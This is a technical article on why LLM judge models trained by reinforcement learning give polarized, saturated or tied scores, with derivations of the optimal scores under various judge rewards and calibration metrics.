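# Degenerate Scoring in Judge Models Trained by Reinforcement Learning

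## How judge models are trained and what makes their scores degenerate

A judge model is a language model that reads another model's answer and outputs a score or verdict. Developers use judges to rank models before deployment, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that judges also supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning gives each of a model's outputs a numerical reward and makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned high rewards. Many developers now train the judge itself this way, which can cause its scores to drift to the ends of the scale, settle on a single value, or be the same for answers of different quality. Scores are degenerate when they lose information about quality in one of these ways.

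Judge models are used because programs can check only some kinds of work. A short script can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run unit tests on code, but medical advice, essays and research reports have no answer key, and human grading is costly and noisy. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the alternatives for such work. Older reward models output only a number, which comes from an extra output layer. A judge writes its assessment as text, often after some reasoning, and the training software extracts the score from that text. A judge that decides only whether an answer is correct, or meets a requirement, is called a verifier.

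### The two training loops

Training involves two loops. In one, the judge trains on labelled answers. It scores each answer and receives a reward, called the judge reward, that depends on how well its score fits the label. In the other, the judge's scores are used to train the policy, the model that produces the answers. The judge reward is therefore different from the scores the judge gives, although both drive the same kind of algorithm.

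Reinforcement learning suits judge training because a program can check the judge's verdict against a label. *CE-RM* (2026) observes that this check is easy with most preference datasets, which consist of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on outcomes as the dominant way to train judges. In the basic form of this training, the judge receives a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if not.

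Labels can also be produced without human raters. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) created 22,000 labelled pairs. For chat prompts, they had a model answer a distorted version of the instruction and used the result as the worse answer. For mathematics, they used solutions that ended in a wrong result. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) treated GPT-4's scores as the truth. Whatever the source, the judge is rewarded for agreeing with the label, so it can also earn reward by matching a label that is wrong.

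Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran both loops in a controlled setting. A large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied labels from 0 to 9 for about 164,000 training examples. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate its reasoning and scores, and then went through reinforcement learning with a reward that falls with the squared distance from the label:

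judge reward = 1 − (predicted score − label)² / 81

Here 81 is the largest possible squared error, and an invalid score earns −1. The trained judges then graded the answers of three other models as those models trained on about 117,000 new prompts for up to 1,200 steps. Each model's reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, because this average distinguishes between answers more finely than a single digit does.

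The amount of reinforcement learning used to train a judge varies widely between projects. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that it mainly taught their judges to format their output, reducing malformed judgments from 5–10% to under 1%. Chen and colleagues trained JudgeLRM by reinforcement learning alone. The judge reward should therefore affect judges like JudgeLRM more than those that mainly learn formatting from it.

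Most projects finish training the judge before they start training the policy. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which describes an industrial system, trained its judge on a fixed preference dataset and then froze it. When a reference answer was available, the policy received a reward of 1 if the judge rated its output at least as good as the reference, and 0 otherwise.

### What a judge outputs

Suppose a user asks whether to take iron tablets with coffee, and the model replies, "Better not. Coffee reduces how much iron you absorb, so wait an hour."

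A pointwise judge reads a single reply on its own and gives it a score, such as 7.5. The pointwise version of J1 reasons first, then gives a score from 0 to 10 in steps as small as 0.1.

A pairwise judge compares the reply with another one, such as "Yes, that is fine", and outputs "A" if it prefers the first. Some pairwise judges score both replies instead. JudgeLRM, for example, gives each a whole number from 1 to 10, so it might output 8 and 2 here.

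A checklist judge answers yes-or-no questions about the reply, and a formula turns the answers into a score. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both divide the total weight of the criteria the reply meets by the total weight of all the criteria. For example, the reply scores 5/6, or 0.83, if it advises against coffee (weight 3), gives the reason (weight 1) and says how long to wait (weight 1), but doesn't suggest another drink (weight 1).

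The formats differ in what information they preserve. Xie and colleagues point out that two checklist scores yield a preference between two answers, but a preference does not show which criteria an answer failed. A checklist total also loses information. One of their datasets has two hard criteria of weight 3 and four soft ones of weight 1, so the 64 possible patterns of yes and no produce only eleven totals. An answer gets 7 out of 10 whether it fails only one hard criterion or only three soft ones.

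A judge's output can have a different format from its training labels. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their pointwise judge on pairs of answers. It scored each answer separately and earned a reward of 1 if the better answer got the higher score. Scores of 9.9 and 0.1 therefore earn the same reward as 6.1 and 6.0, because the reward does not depend on the size of the gap.

### One GRPO step for a judge

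Both loops usually use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for training. GRPO compares several outputs for the same prompt with one another, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate the expected reward. For a judge, one training step runs as follows.

The judge grades the same answer several times, with some randomness in its sampling. Whitehouse and colleagues drew five judgments per prompt; Liu, Yu and colleagues drew eight, as did *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). Each judgment earns its reward against the label. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each judgment, which Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, write as:

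Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of judgment i, μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, if an answer has the label 6 on the 0–9 scale and the judge's eight attempts score it 3, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the squared-error rewards defined above have a mean of 0.963 and a standard deviation of 0.045.

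| Sampled score | Number of judgments | Judge reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1.000 | +0.82 |
| 5 or 7 | 2 | 0.988 | +0.54 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.951 | −0.27 |
| 3 or 9 | 2 | 0.889 | −1.63 |

Finally, the algorithm updates the judge by raising the probability of judgments with positive advantages and lowering the probability of those with negative advantages, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule limits the change. In the set-up of Liu, Yu and colleagues, the algorithm stops pushing the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word) up once it exceeds 1.3 times its old value, or down once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

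An attempt's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other attempts. The score of 8 earned 95% of the maximum reward, but training still made it less likely because the other attempts did better on average. The rewards span just 0.11, but dividing by their spread produces advantages more than two units apart and introduces a bias. If all eight attempts give the same score, every advantage is zero, whether or not that score is right. A judge that gives a 9 every time to an answer that deserves a 6 therefore gets no correction from that example.

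The advantage is also a single number for the whole judgment, including the reasoning. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback* criticises this because the reward gives no direct guidance where the judge chooses and weighs its criteria.

Training the policy uses the same arithmetic, but with several answers to one prompt instead of several judgments of one answer, and with the judge's scores in place of rᵢ. Any flaw in those scores therefore carries over directly into the advantages.

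### Three kinds of degenerate score

Polarized scores cluster at both ends of the scale even though the answers differ by degrees. For example, five essays that deserve 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 get 0, 0, 10, 10 and 10, which preserves only part of their ranking and loses how far apart they are in quality. Whitehouse and colleagues observed a milder effect in a judge trained by reinforcement learning. Their pairwise judge with scores used fewer distinct values than their pointwise judge and left wider gaps between the better and the worse answer. They attribute this to the pairwise judge seeing both answers at once.

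Scores are saturated when they cluster at one end of the scale, usually the top. In the extreme case, the judge gives nearly every answer the same verdict. *QUEST* (2026), a project on training research agents, ran into both problems during reward design. When the judge rated each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, the score was near 1 in about half of all cases. The developers then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger teacher model, and it answered "lose" almost every time. That verdict may well have been right, since the policy was still early in training and worse than the teacher, but it was useless for training because it did not separate the policy's better reports from its worse ones. Both failures came from the scoring schemes, and the project does not present them as effects of reinforcement learning on the judge.

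Tied scores are identical scores for different answers to the same prompt. They can occur anywhere on the scale, so scores may look well spread in a histogram even when many pairs tie. The tie rate depends heavily on the judge. *IdeaReward* (2026) compares graders of research ideas and found that language models restricted to whole-number ratings often tied on more than 40–60% of pairs, while the project's own trained reward models tied on about 1% or less. *IRPM* (2026) reports an average tie rate of 8.2% for a trained pointwise judge.

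A judge can give many extreme scores and still be accurate. If half the answers are excellent and half are worthless, a good judge's scores form two peaks. Xie and colleagues built such a case into their test data, where each question has one answer that scores 10, one that scores between 0 and 3, and two whose scores are less predictable. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) shows a real distribution with two peaks. Its judge used more than 90 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100. With one set of criteria, 47% of the scores for preferred answers were 80 or higher. Rejected answers had a second peak below 10, which held 19% of their scores, compared with 5% of the scores for preferred answers. The peaks reflected which answers were preferred, but far from perfectly, since 28% of the scores for rejected answers were also 80 or higher. Determining whether scores are degenerate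 therefore requires comparing them with the quality of the answers, not just looking at the shape of their distribution.

### Measuring the damage

Calibration and discrimination need separate measures. A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers it scores 0.8 are correct. It discriminates well if it scores better answers above worse ones. An invented example shows how much the two properties can differ. Three judges each estimate the probability that each of ten answers to one prompt is correct, where six are correct and four are not. The extreme judge gives 1 to six answers, five of which are correct, and 0 to the other four, one of which is correct. The average judge gives every answer 0.6. The rescaled judge groups the answers as the extreme judge does, but scores each one by the share of correct answers in its group,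 which is 5/6 or 1/4.

| | Extreme judge | Average judge | Rescaled judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five correct answers | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| One correct answer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Three incorrect answers | 0 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| One incorrect answer | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| True negative rate | 75% | 0% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
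| Expected calibration error | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Tie rate | 47% | 100% | 47% |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label, counting a score above 0.5 as "correct". For judges that compare answers, it is the share of pairs in the right order; *IRPM* gives a tie half credit, the expected result of a coin toss. Accuracy can make a constant verdict look better than it is. The average judge accepts every answer and reaches 60% because 60% of the answers are correct. The true positive rate (the share of correct answers that the judge accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of incorrect answers that it rejects) make a constant verdict easy to spot.

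AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It doesn't require a score cut-off. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5 (*Agentic Confidence Calibration*, 2026).

Expected calibration error sorts the scores into bins and compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that are in fact correct:

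ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |share correct − average score|

Its value depends on the choice of bins, and it can miss the problem shown in the middle column. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that a model can reach zero error by matching its confidence to its overall accuracy, even if it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and therefore also reports AUROC. Overconfidence, shown in the left column, is the more familiar fault in practice, and *Calibrating LLM Judges* describes judges as systematically overconfident.

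The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability q and the outcome c, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Lower values are better. The metric reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why the uncalibrated extreme judge still beats the perfectly calibrated average judge. It is also a proper scoring rule, so a judge does best on average by reporting the true probability.

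Whether the extreme judge or the rescaled judge scores the answers can make almost no difference to a policy in training. Both judges give only two values and rank the answers identically, so they produce almost the same advantages after GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Poor calibration is a problem for other uses of the scores, such as comparing them across prompts or filtering answers by a threshold.

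Ties within a group do matter, and two further measures track them. The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers to the same prompt that have identical scores, averaged over prompts. The share of uniform groups is the proportion of prompts for which every sampled answer gets the same score. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with eight answers, of which six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Fifteen of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 53.6%, but the group is not uniform, so the policy can still learn from it.

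A judge's good results on a fixed test set do not guarantee that it will provide a good reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies by Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons. The policy that learned from a trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of the policy that learned from the untrained version of that judge. With judges that answered without reasoning, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout, peaking at 961 against 476 for the untrained judge's policy. In a separate test of judges saved at different points in their training, the most accurate judge did not produce the best policy.

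## What scores each judge reward makes optimal

For every judge reward, some report (a verdict or a score) earns the most on average, and we can find it with simple algebra. Training on the reward pushes the judge toward this report, though it may stop before the judge gets there.

Suppose 100 answers look the same to a judge, and 70 of them are labelled "correct". The judge can't tell which 70, so the most informative score for each answer would be the share labelled correct, p = 0.7. When p is 0 or 1, nearly every reward favours the matching end of the scale, and that score is accurate. The rewards differ when p is between 0 and 1. At p = 0.7, some make 0.7 the optimal score, while others make 1 optimal.

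### Verdicts that earn 0 or 1

Take the basic reward first. The judge outputs "correct" with probability x and "incorrect" otherwise, and earns 1 if the verdict matches the label. Its expected reward is

p·x + (1 − p)(1 − x) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·x

The expected reward is a straight line in x, so its maximum lies at one end. With p = 0.7, a judge that outputs "correct" 70% of the time earns 0.58 on average, and one that always outputs "correct" earns 0.70. With p = 0.51, the line is almost flat but still rises up to x = 1. The probability of the verdict therefore ends up the same whether the case is close to a coin toss or nearly certain, so it can't serve as a confidence score.

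Trained judges do not go this far, and their verdicts on the same example still vary somewhat. Whitehouse and colleagues took 32 samples from their pairwise judges, and majority voting raised accuracy from 59.8% to 61.3% for the smaller judge and from 69.6% to 70.4% for the larger one. Voting would not have improved accuracy if every sampled verdict on an example had been the same.

When there are only two outcomes, changing the size of the rewards does not help, because the line still slopes the same way and GRPO cancels the change when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried a penalty for wrong verdicts. Their results rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on one benchmark and fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on another, which may be little more than variation between training runs. The sizes matter once a third outcome, such as a tie, has its own reward.

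Another of their rewards targets position bias, the tendency of a pairwise judge to change its verdict when the two answers swap places. The judge sees each pair in both orders and earns 1 only if it is right both times. If answer A is the better one with probability p, and the judge picks A with probability x in each order, it earns on average

p·x² + (1 − p)(1 − x)²

This curve bends upwards, so mixed verdicts lose more reward than before. With p = 0.7, picking A 70% of the time now earns 0.37, while always picking A still earns 0.70. The curve also has a second peak at the wrong end, x = 0, where the judge earns only 0.30. A judge that starts below the curve's lowest point, x = 0.3, gains by moving towards that peak. On one benchmark in the experiment, the consistency reward reduced the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%, while accuracy in a single order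 hardly changed.

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the basic 0/1 reward but does not train on it directly. It samples several judgments for each example, discards those with the wrong verdict, and trains the judge to give the labelled verdict a high log-probability. In its derivation, each example contributes the same number of correct judgments, however rarely the model produces one. The objective for the verdict is then p·log x + (1 − p)·log(1 − x), which is highest at x = p. In principle this removes the pull to the extremes, but in practice the reasoning in the remaining judgments already points to the labelled verdict, so the verdict that follows it can still be close to certain.

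The version that performed best restores the pull. It adds a margin loss, which falls to zero only when the log-probability of the right verdict exceeds that of the wrong one by 10. Write L for the judge's log-odds in favour of the likelier verdict. Between −10 and 10, the expected loss is

10 − (2p − 1)·L

It keeps falling until L reaches 10, which corresponds to a probability of 99.995%, even if p is only 0.51. This version raised the average over four judge benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1. These benchmarks reward correct choices and rankings, so a judge can do well on them even after its probabilities have all moved close to 0 or 1.

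### Scores that earn by their distance from the label

Many judges output a number instead of a verdict. Let the label y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and let the judge's score s be between 0 and 1.

If the reward is 1 − |s − y|, the expected reward is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·s. This is the same formula as for the 0/1 verdict, with the score in place of the verdict's probability, so the best score is 0 or 1. This happens because the median label minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of a set of zeros and ones is whichever value is more common.

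Squared error works differently. The expected reward for 1 − (s − y)² has the slope 2(p − s), which is positive below p and negative above it, so the best score is exactly p. The logarithmic reward, log s for a correct answer and log(1 − s) for an incorrect one, has the slope p/s − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is also zero at s = p. Both are proper scoring rules. For an answer with p = 0.7, the expected rewards are:

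| Stated score | Absolute error | Squared error | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.79 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −∞ |

With graded labels, absolute error is less harmful. Suppose similar answers receive the label 2 in 40% of cases, 5 in 20% and 9 in 40%. Absolute error then favours the median, 5, and squared error the mean, 5.4. Capping the penalty for large errors can undo this. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a fast mode that outputs a score without reasoning, and rewards it for matching the score from the judge's full mode. The reward is 2 minus the absolute error, but never less than 0, so a miss of two or more points earns nothing. In the example, a score of 5 earns 0.4 on average, while 2 and 9 each earn 0.8, so the cut-off moves the best score from the middle of the labels to either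 2 or 9.

Proper scoring rules reward the judge for stating its true estimate, but they do not preserve variation in the scores it samples. If the judge states score s with probability π(s), and that score earns R(s) on average, its expected reward is the sum of π(s)·R(s) over all scores. This is again linear in the probabilities, so the best judge always states the same score for a given input.

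That matters for judges like those of Liu, Yu and colleagues, who trained them on squared error but rewarded the policy with the probability-weighted average of the possible digits. If one answer's labels average 5.6 and another's average 6.4, the best single digit for both is 6. At the optimum, the judge gives that digit a probability of 1, so both answers get a weighted average of 6.0. Training on the judge reward therefore makes the average less sensitive to the fine differences it is meant to capture. The effect was probably small in their judges, since reinforcement learning mainly improved the formatting. A judge that may write decimals avoids the problem because it can output 5.6 and 6.4 directly.

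### A clamped logarithm

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads two solutions to a problem and rates how likely each is to be correct on a scale from 0 to 10. They wanted it to use the whole scale even though the labels are binary, and rejected squared error because it "often pushes predictions to the extremes".

As a statement about the best score to report, this contradicts the derivation above, but it could still be true in practice for two reasons. Careful checking often settles whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right, so p itself may be close to 0 or 1 once the verifier has finished reasoning. Squared error also gives only a small penalty for rounding the score to 0 or 1 when p is already close to that value. If p is 0.9, reporting 1 instead of 0.9 lowers the expected reward by only 0.01, and a slight bias in the training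 algorithm could outweigh that loss.

They chose a logarithmic reward instead. Because the logarithm of 0 is infinite, they first squeeze the rating v into the range from 0.1 to 0.9:

p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08·v

The verifier then gets log p̂ for a correct solution and log(1 − p̂) for an incorrect one, and its total reward is the sum over both solutions. With this logarithmic reward, the expected value is highest when p̂ equals p, the probability that the solution is correct. The best rating is therefore v = (p − 0.1)/0.08, capped at the ends of the scale. A solution with a 70% chance of being correct should get 7.5, and any solution with a chance of 90% or more should get 10.

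| Chance of being correct | Best rating, absolute error | Best rating, squared error | Best rating, clamped logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 6.25 |
| 70% | 10 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 97% | 10 | 9.7 | 10 |

The clamp therefore stretches the scale around its midpoint and cuts off both ends. A user who reads 7.5 as 75% overestimates slightly, but can correct this with the formula for p̂. Nothing can recover the difference between 90% and 99%, because both have the same best rating. On easy problems, a strong verifier would give mostly ratings of exactly 10. Clamping to the range 0.01 to 0.99 instead would keep the logarithm finite and saturate only above 99%.

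Before training, the verifier gave high ratings to almost everything. Training taught it to recognise incorrect solutions, including pairs in which both were wrong, rather than simply pushing its ratings to the ends of the scale. The second stage of training added coding problems, and the ratings for these clustered around 5. Garg and colleagues suspected that the problems were too hard for the length of reasoning they allowed. The formula is consistent with that explanation, since 5 is the best rating when p is 0.5. A reward of this kind can therefore produce a nearly constant score in the middle of the scale if the judge cannot tell good solutions from bad ones. To remedy this, the researchers doubled the maximum length to 16,384 tokens, filtered out the hardest problems, enlarged the batch and added a small bonus for varied output.

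### A linear bonus for confidence

Confidence can also enter as one part of a larger reward. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, trained a verifier to decide whether a source document supports a claim. It outputs a label ("Attributable" or "Not Attributable"), matching passages, a chain of reasoning, a diagnosis of any error, and a confidence γ between 0 and 1. If the label is right, the confidence adds 0.15γ to the reward; if it is wrong, it subtracts 0.10γ. When the label has a chance c of being right, the expected contribution is

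0.15·c·γ − 0.10·(1 − c)·γ = (0.25·c − 0.10)·γ

When c exceeds 40%, the bracket is positive and full confidence is optimal. With only two labels, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so a verifier that picks it should always state a confidence of 1. Even a verifier that guesses at random earns 0.025 this way.

Yuan and colleagues justify the unequal weights by saying that, in safety-critical use, a confident mistake does more harm than a confident success does good. That would justify a penalty larger than the bonus, but they made it smaller. Swapping the two weights would raise the threshold to 60%, but the best confidence would still be either 0 or 1, as it is for any term proportional to γ. Subtracting a multiple of the squared difference between γ and the outcome would make γ = c optimal. Two of the outputs they print state confidences of 0.85 and 0.92, so the trained verifier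 evidently had not learned to state only 0 or 1.

The rest of the reward shows how a bias towards one verdict can arise. The label and the diagnosis each have a weight of 0.15. A verifier that rejects a claim can earn the full diagnosis score by naming an error and proposing a fix, and if the claim was in fact supported, it still gets 30% of that score. A verifier that wrongly accepts a claim and names no error gets nothing for the diagnosis. Let a be the chance that the source supports the claim. With full confidence and equally good reasoning, these parts of the reward add up to:

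- "Attributable": 0.55·a − 0.10
- "Not Attributable": 0.45 − 0.505·a

The two are equal at a = 0.52, so rejection is the better choice even for claims that are slightly more likely to be supported than not. Training increased wrongful rejections from 31.8% to 35.9% of supported claims. Yuan and colleagues attribute the bias to the diagnosis score in one place and to the confidence term in another. The arithmetic supports the first explanation, because the confidence term applies equally to both labels and removing it would move the threshold further from one half, to 0.54. Still, a shift of two percentage points in the threshold may be too small to explain the whole increase.

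### Scores that earn by their order

J1's pointwise judge receives a reward of 1 if it scores the preferred answer in a pair higher than the other, so the best score for an answer depends on the scores of the answers it is paired with.

Suppose an answer is the preferred one with probability q, and the rival's score is independent of which answer is preferred. Let F(s) be the share of rivals that score below s, and leave ties aside for now. If the answer is the preferred one, the order is right with probability F(s); otherwise it is right with probability 1 − F(s). The expected reward is

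q·F(s) + (1 − q)(1 − F(s)) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)·F(s)

F(s) can only rise with s, so the best score is the top of the scale if q is above one half and the bottom if it is below, whether the preference is modest or strong. For example, if rivals' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and q is 0.6, a score of 6 earns 0.52 and a score of 10 earns 0.60.

This result depends on the independence assumption. A judge that has already learned something gives higher scores to better rivals, so an answer is less likely to beat a rival with a high score than one with a low score. Let q(s) be the probability that the answer beats a rival with score s. Raising the answer's score past a group of rivals increases the expected reward only if the answer beats more than half of them, so the best score is where q(s) drops below one half.

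Suppose an answer's rivals are equally likely to score 2, 5 or 8, and the answer is better than 90% of those scored 2, 70% of those scored 5 and 30% of those scored 8. Scoring the answer 10 ranks it above all of them and gives an average reward of 0.63. Scoring it 6 or 7 ranks it above only those scored 2 or 5 and gives 0.77. An ordering reward can therefore sustain a graded scale once the judge has one, but it leads to extreme scores when the rivals' scores carry little information about their quality.

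The training pairs matter for the same reason. In J1's chat data, one answer responds to the real instruction and the other to a distorted version of it. If the judge can tell which kind an answer is by reading it alone, the other answer's score adds no information, q(s) is close to 0 or 1 everywhere, and scores at the ends of the scale are among the best. The judge has more reason to use middle scores when the answers in a pair differ by degree.

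Ties also weaken the pull to the ends of the scale. Equal scores presumably earn nothing, because they do not put the preferred answer first. Suppose 40% of rivals score 10, 40% score 0 and the rest lie well inside the scale, again independently of which answer is preferred. With q = 0.6, a score of 10 earns only 0.36 because it often ties. A score of 9.9 earns 0.52, because it ranks below the rivals at 10 and so gets the order right whenever one of them is the better answer. An answer that is certain to be preferred gains nothing by moving, because ranking below a rival at 10 earns nothing, just as a tie does. Uncertain answers therefore move inward while certain ones can stay, which restores some of the ranking. But the move only has to be large enough to avoid ties, so a score of 9.9 does not mean that the answer is almost perfect.

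Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pairwise judge that gives two scores and then a verdict. Its reward depends only on the verdict, so no score is better than any other under that reward. This judge was slightly less accurate than the one whose scores had to be in the right order, by 0.3 to 5.3 points across six benchmarks. Pairwise accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether the reward has given the scores any meaning.

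### How wide a gap is worth having

Without noise, the smallest gap in the right direction would earn the full reward. But sampled scores vary, so a wider gap makes accidental reversals less likely. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides a formula for this effect. Its judge checks an answer against a list of criteria. The score for each criterion is the probability of "true" minus the probability of "false", and the answer's score is the weighted average of these, from −1 to 1.

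During training, the judge grades each of the two answers n times. A sampled score for the preferred answer earns 1 if it is above the rival's average score, and a sampled score for the rival earns 1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. If the noise is independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ for both answers, and Δ is the gap between their mean scores, the expected reward is

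Φ( Δ / (σ·√(1 + 1/n)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With σ = 1, the formula gives the following values. Six is the number of samples in their training settings.

| Gap Δ | Expected reward, n = 1 | Expected reward, n = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.997 |

Widening the gap always raises the reward, but by less with each step. With a single sample, going from a gap of 1 to 3 raises the reward from 0.76 to 0.98, and going from 3 to 4 adds only about 0.015. Since the reward depends only on the ratio of Δ to σ, halving the judge's noise raises it as much as doubling the gap. A judge that becomes consistent therefore doesn't need extreme scores to earn a high reward.

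Adding the same amount to both mean scores does not change the expected reward, so a pair with means of 0.8 and 0.9 earns as much as one with means of −0.5 and −0.4 if the noise is the same. Scores can therefore cluster near the top of the range without any loss of reward, and the training gives no basis for a fixed "good enough" threshold. Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected reward exceeds one half exactly when the preferred answer has the higher mean score. This result concerns only the order of the two means, so it does not guarantee that a score of 0.8 means the same for two different prompts.

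The reward also favours the widest possible gap when preferences are uncertain. If the label favours the first answer with probability q, the expected reward is (1 − q) + (2q − 1)·Φ(…), which rises with the gap for any q above one half. The best gap is therefore the same whether a preference holds 51% or 99% of the time, although the incentive to widen the gap is much weaker at 51%.

The assumption of normal noise fails near the ends of the scale, because scores there cannot vary past the end. If scores also vary less there, extreme scores combine a wide gap with low noise, and the reward favours them more strongly than the formula suggests. Even so, the ordering reward improved discrimination. The judge's benchmark average rose from 69.3 before reinforcement learning to 73.1 afterwards, although this gain also reflects the training of the model that writes the criteria.

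### A reward with several terms

Chen and colleagues combined order and distance in the reward for JudgeLRM, whose scores run from 1 to 10. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, it has three terms:

- The relation term is 2 if the scores put the answers in the same order as the labels, and −1.5 otherwise.
- The absolute term is 1 if both scores match the labels exactly, and 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2 points.
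- The confidence term is 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as the gap between the labels.

When the labels are predictable, copying them is best. If they are certain to be 8 and 5, those scores earn 3.2, while 10 and 1 earn only 2.2 because they forfeit the absolute term. The confidence term matters when the labels vary. Suppose the first answer is clearly better, but the labels could be 7 and 6, 8 and 6, or 8 and 5:

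| Judge's scores | Labels 7 and 6 (35%) | Labels 8 and 6 (35%) | Labels 8 and 5 (30%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.81 |
| 8 and 6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.88 |
| 8 and 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.92 |

The widest of the three gaps gets the highest reward, although it is the least likely to be correct. Without the confidence term, it would get the lowest. The incentive to widen the gap is limited because the judge loses the 0.6 if its total error exceeds 2 points.

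Uncertainty about the order has a larger effect. Suppose the labels are 8 and 5 with a probability of 60%, and 5 and 8 otherwise. Squared error would favour the means, 6.8 and 6.2, and the narrow gap would reflect the uncertainty. Under JudgeLRM's reward, the best scores are 8 and 5, with an average reward of 1.32. The penalty for the wrong order is 1.5 whether the gap is one point or nine, so the reward doesn't encourage narrower gaps when the order is uncertain. The judge's gaps therefore indicate how far apart the labels tend to be if its order is right, but not how likely that is.

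Removing the absolute and confidence terms together lowered JudgeLRM's agreement with human verdicts from 78.3% to 75.8%. At least one of the terms is useful, but the experiment does not separate their effects, and agreement does not show how removing them affected the score gaps.

### What a tie earns

The payoff for a tie determines how often a judge should call one. Suppose a correct choice earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a tie 0.2. If the judge chooses the answer more likely to be better and is right with probability c, it earns 2c − 1 on average. This is less than 0.2 when c is below 60%, so the judge should call a tie on those pairs. For a tie payoff of t, the threshold is (1 + t)/2. A payoff of 0.5 makes ties optimal up to 75%, and a payoff of 0 or less never makes them better than choosing.

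A small reward for ties can therefore remove a lot of information. A judge that is right on 58% of difficult pairs earns an average of 0.16 by choosing and 0.2 by calling a tie. Calling ties deprives the policy of the weak but useful signal that the choices would have given. The judge also stops learning from these pairs, because when it calls a tie in every sample of a group, all the samples earn the same reward.

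In J1 and JudgeLRM, a judge that gives both answers the same score gets no more reward than one that prefers the wrong answer, unless the labels are also tied. Neither reward therefore encourages the judge to give tied scores when it is unsure. J1's pointwise judge still produced some ties because it scores each answer without seeing the other.

Yang and colleagues instead use a tie to mean that the two answers are equally good, so the judge cannot use it to express doubt. Their judge, FairJudge, can output "A wins", "B wins" or "tie", and it receives a reward of 2 if its verdict agrees with the labelled scores and 0 if it does not. A tie is correct only when the two labelled scores are equal. If equal labels are impossible and A and B are each 50% likely to be better, a tie receives 0 and choosing either answer receives 1 on average.

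The best verdict is the most probable of the three, which puts rare verdicts at a disadvantage. Ties make up only 3.9% of the comparisons that Yang and colleagues sampled for their training data, while the two kinds of win make up 47.1% and 48.9%. A tie is therefore the best verdict only when the evidence in the answers is at least about 12 times as probable for tied pairs as for pairs with a winner. A judge that can't recognise ties clearly enough to reach that ratio should never call one.

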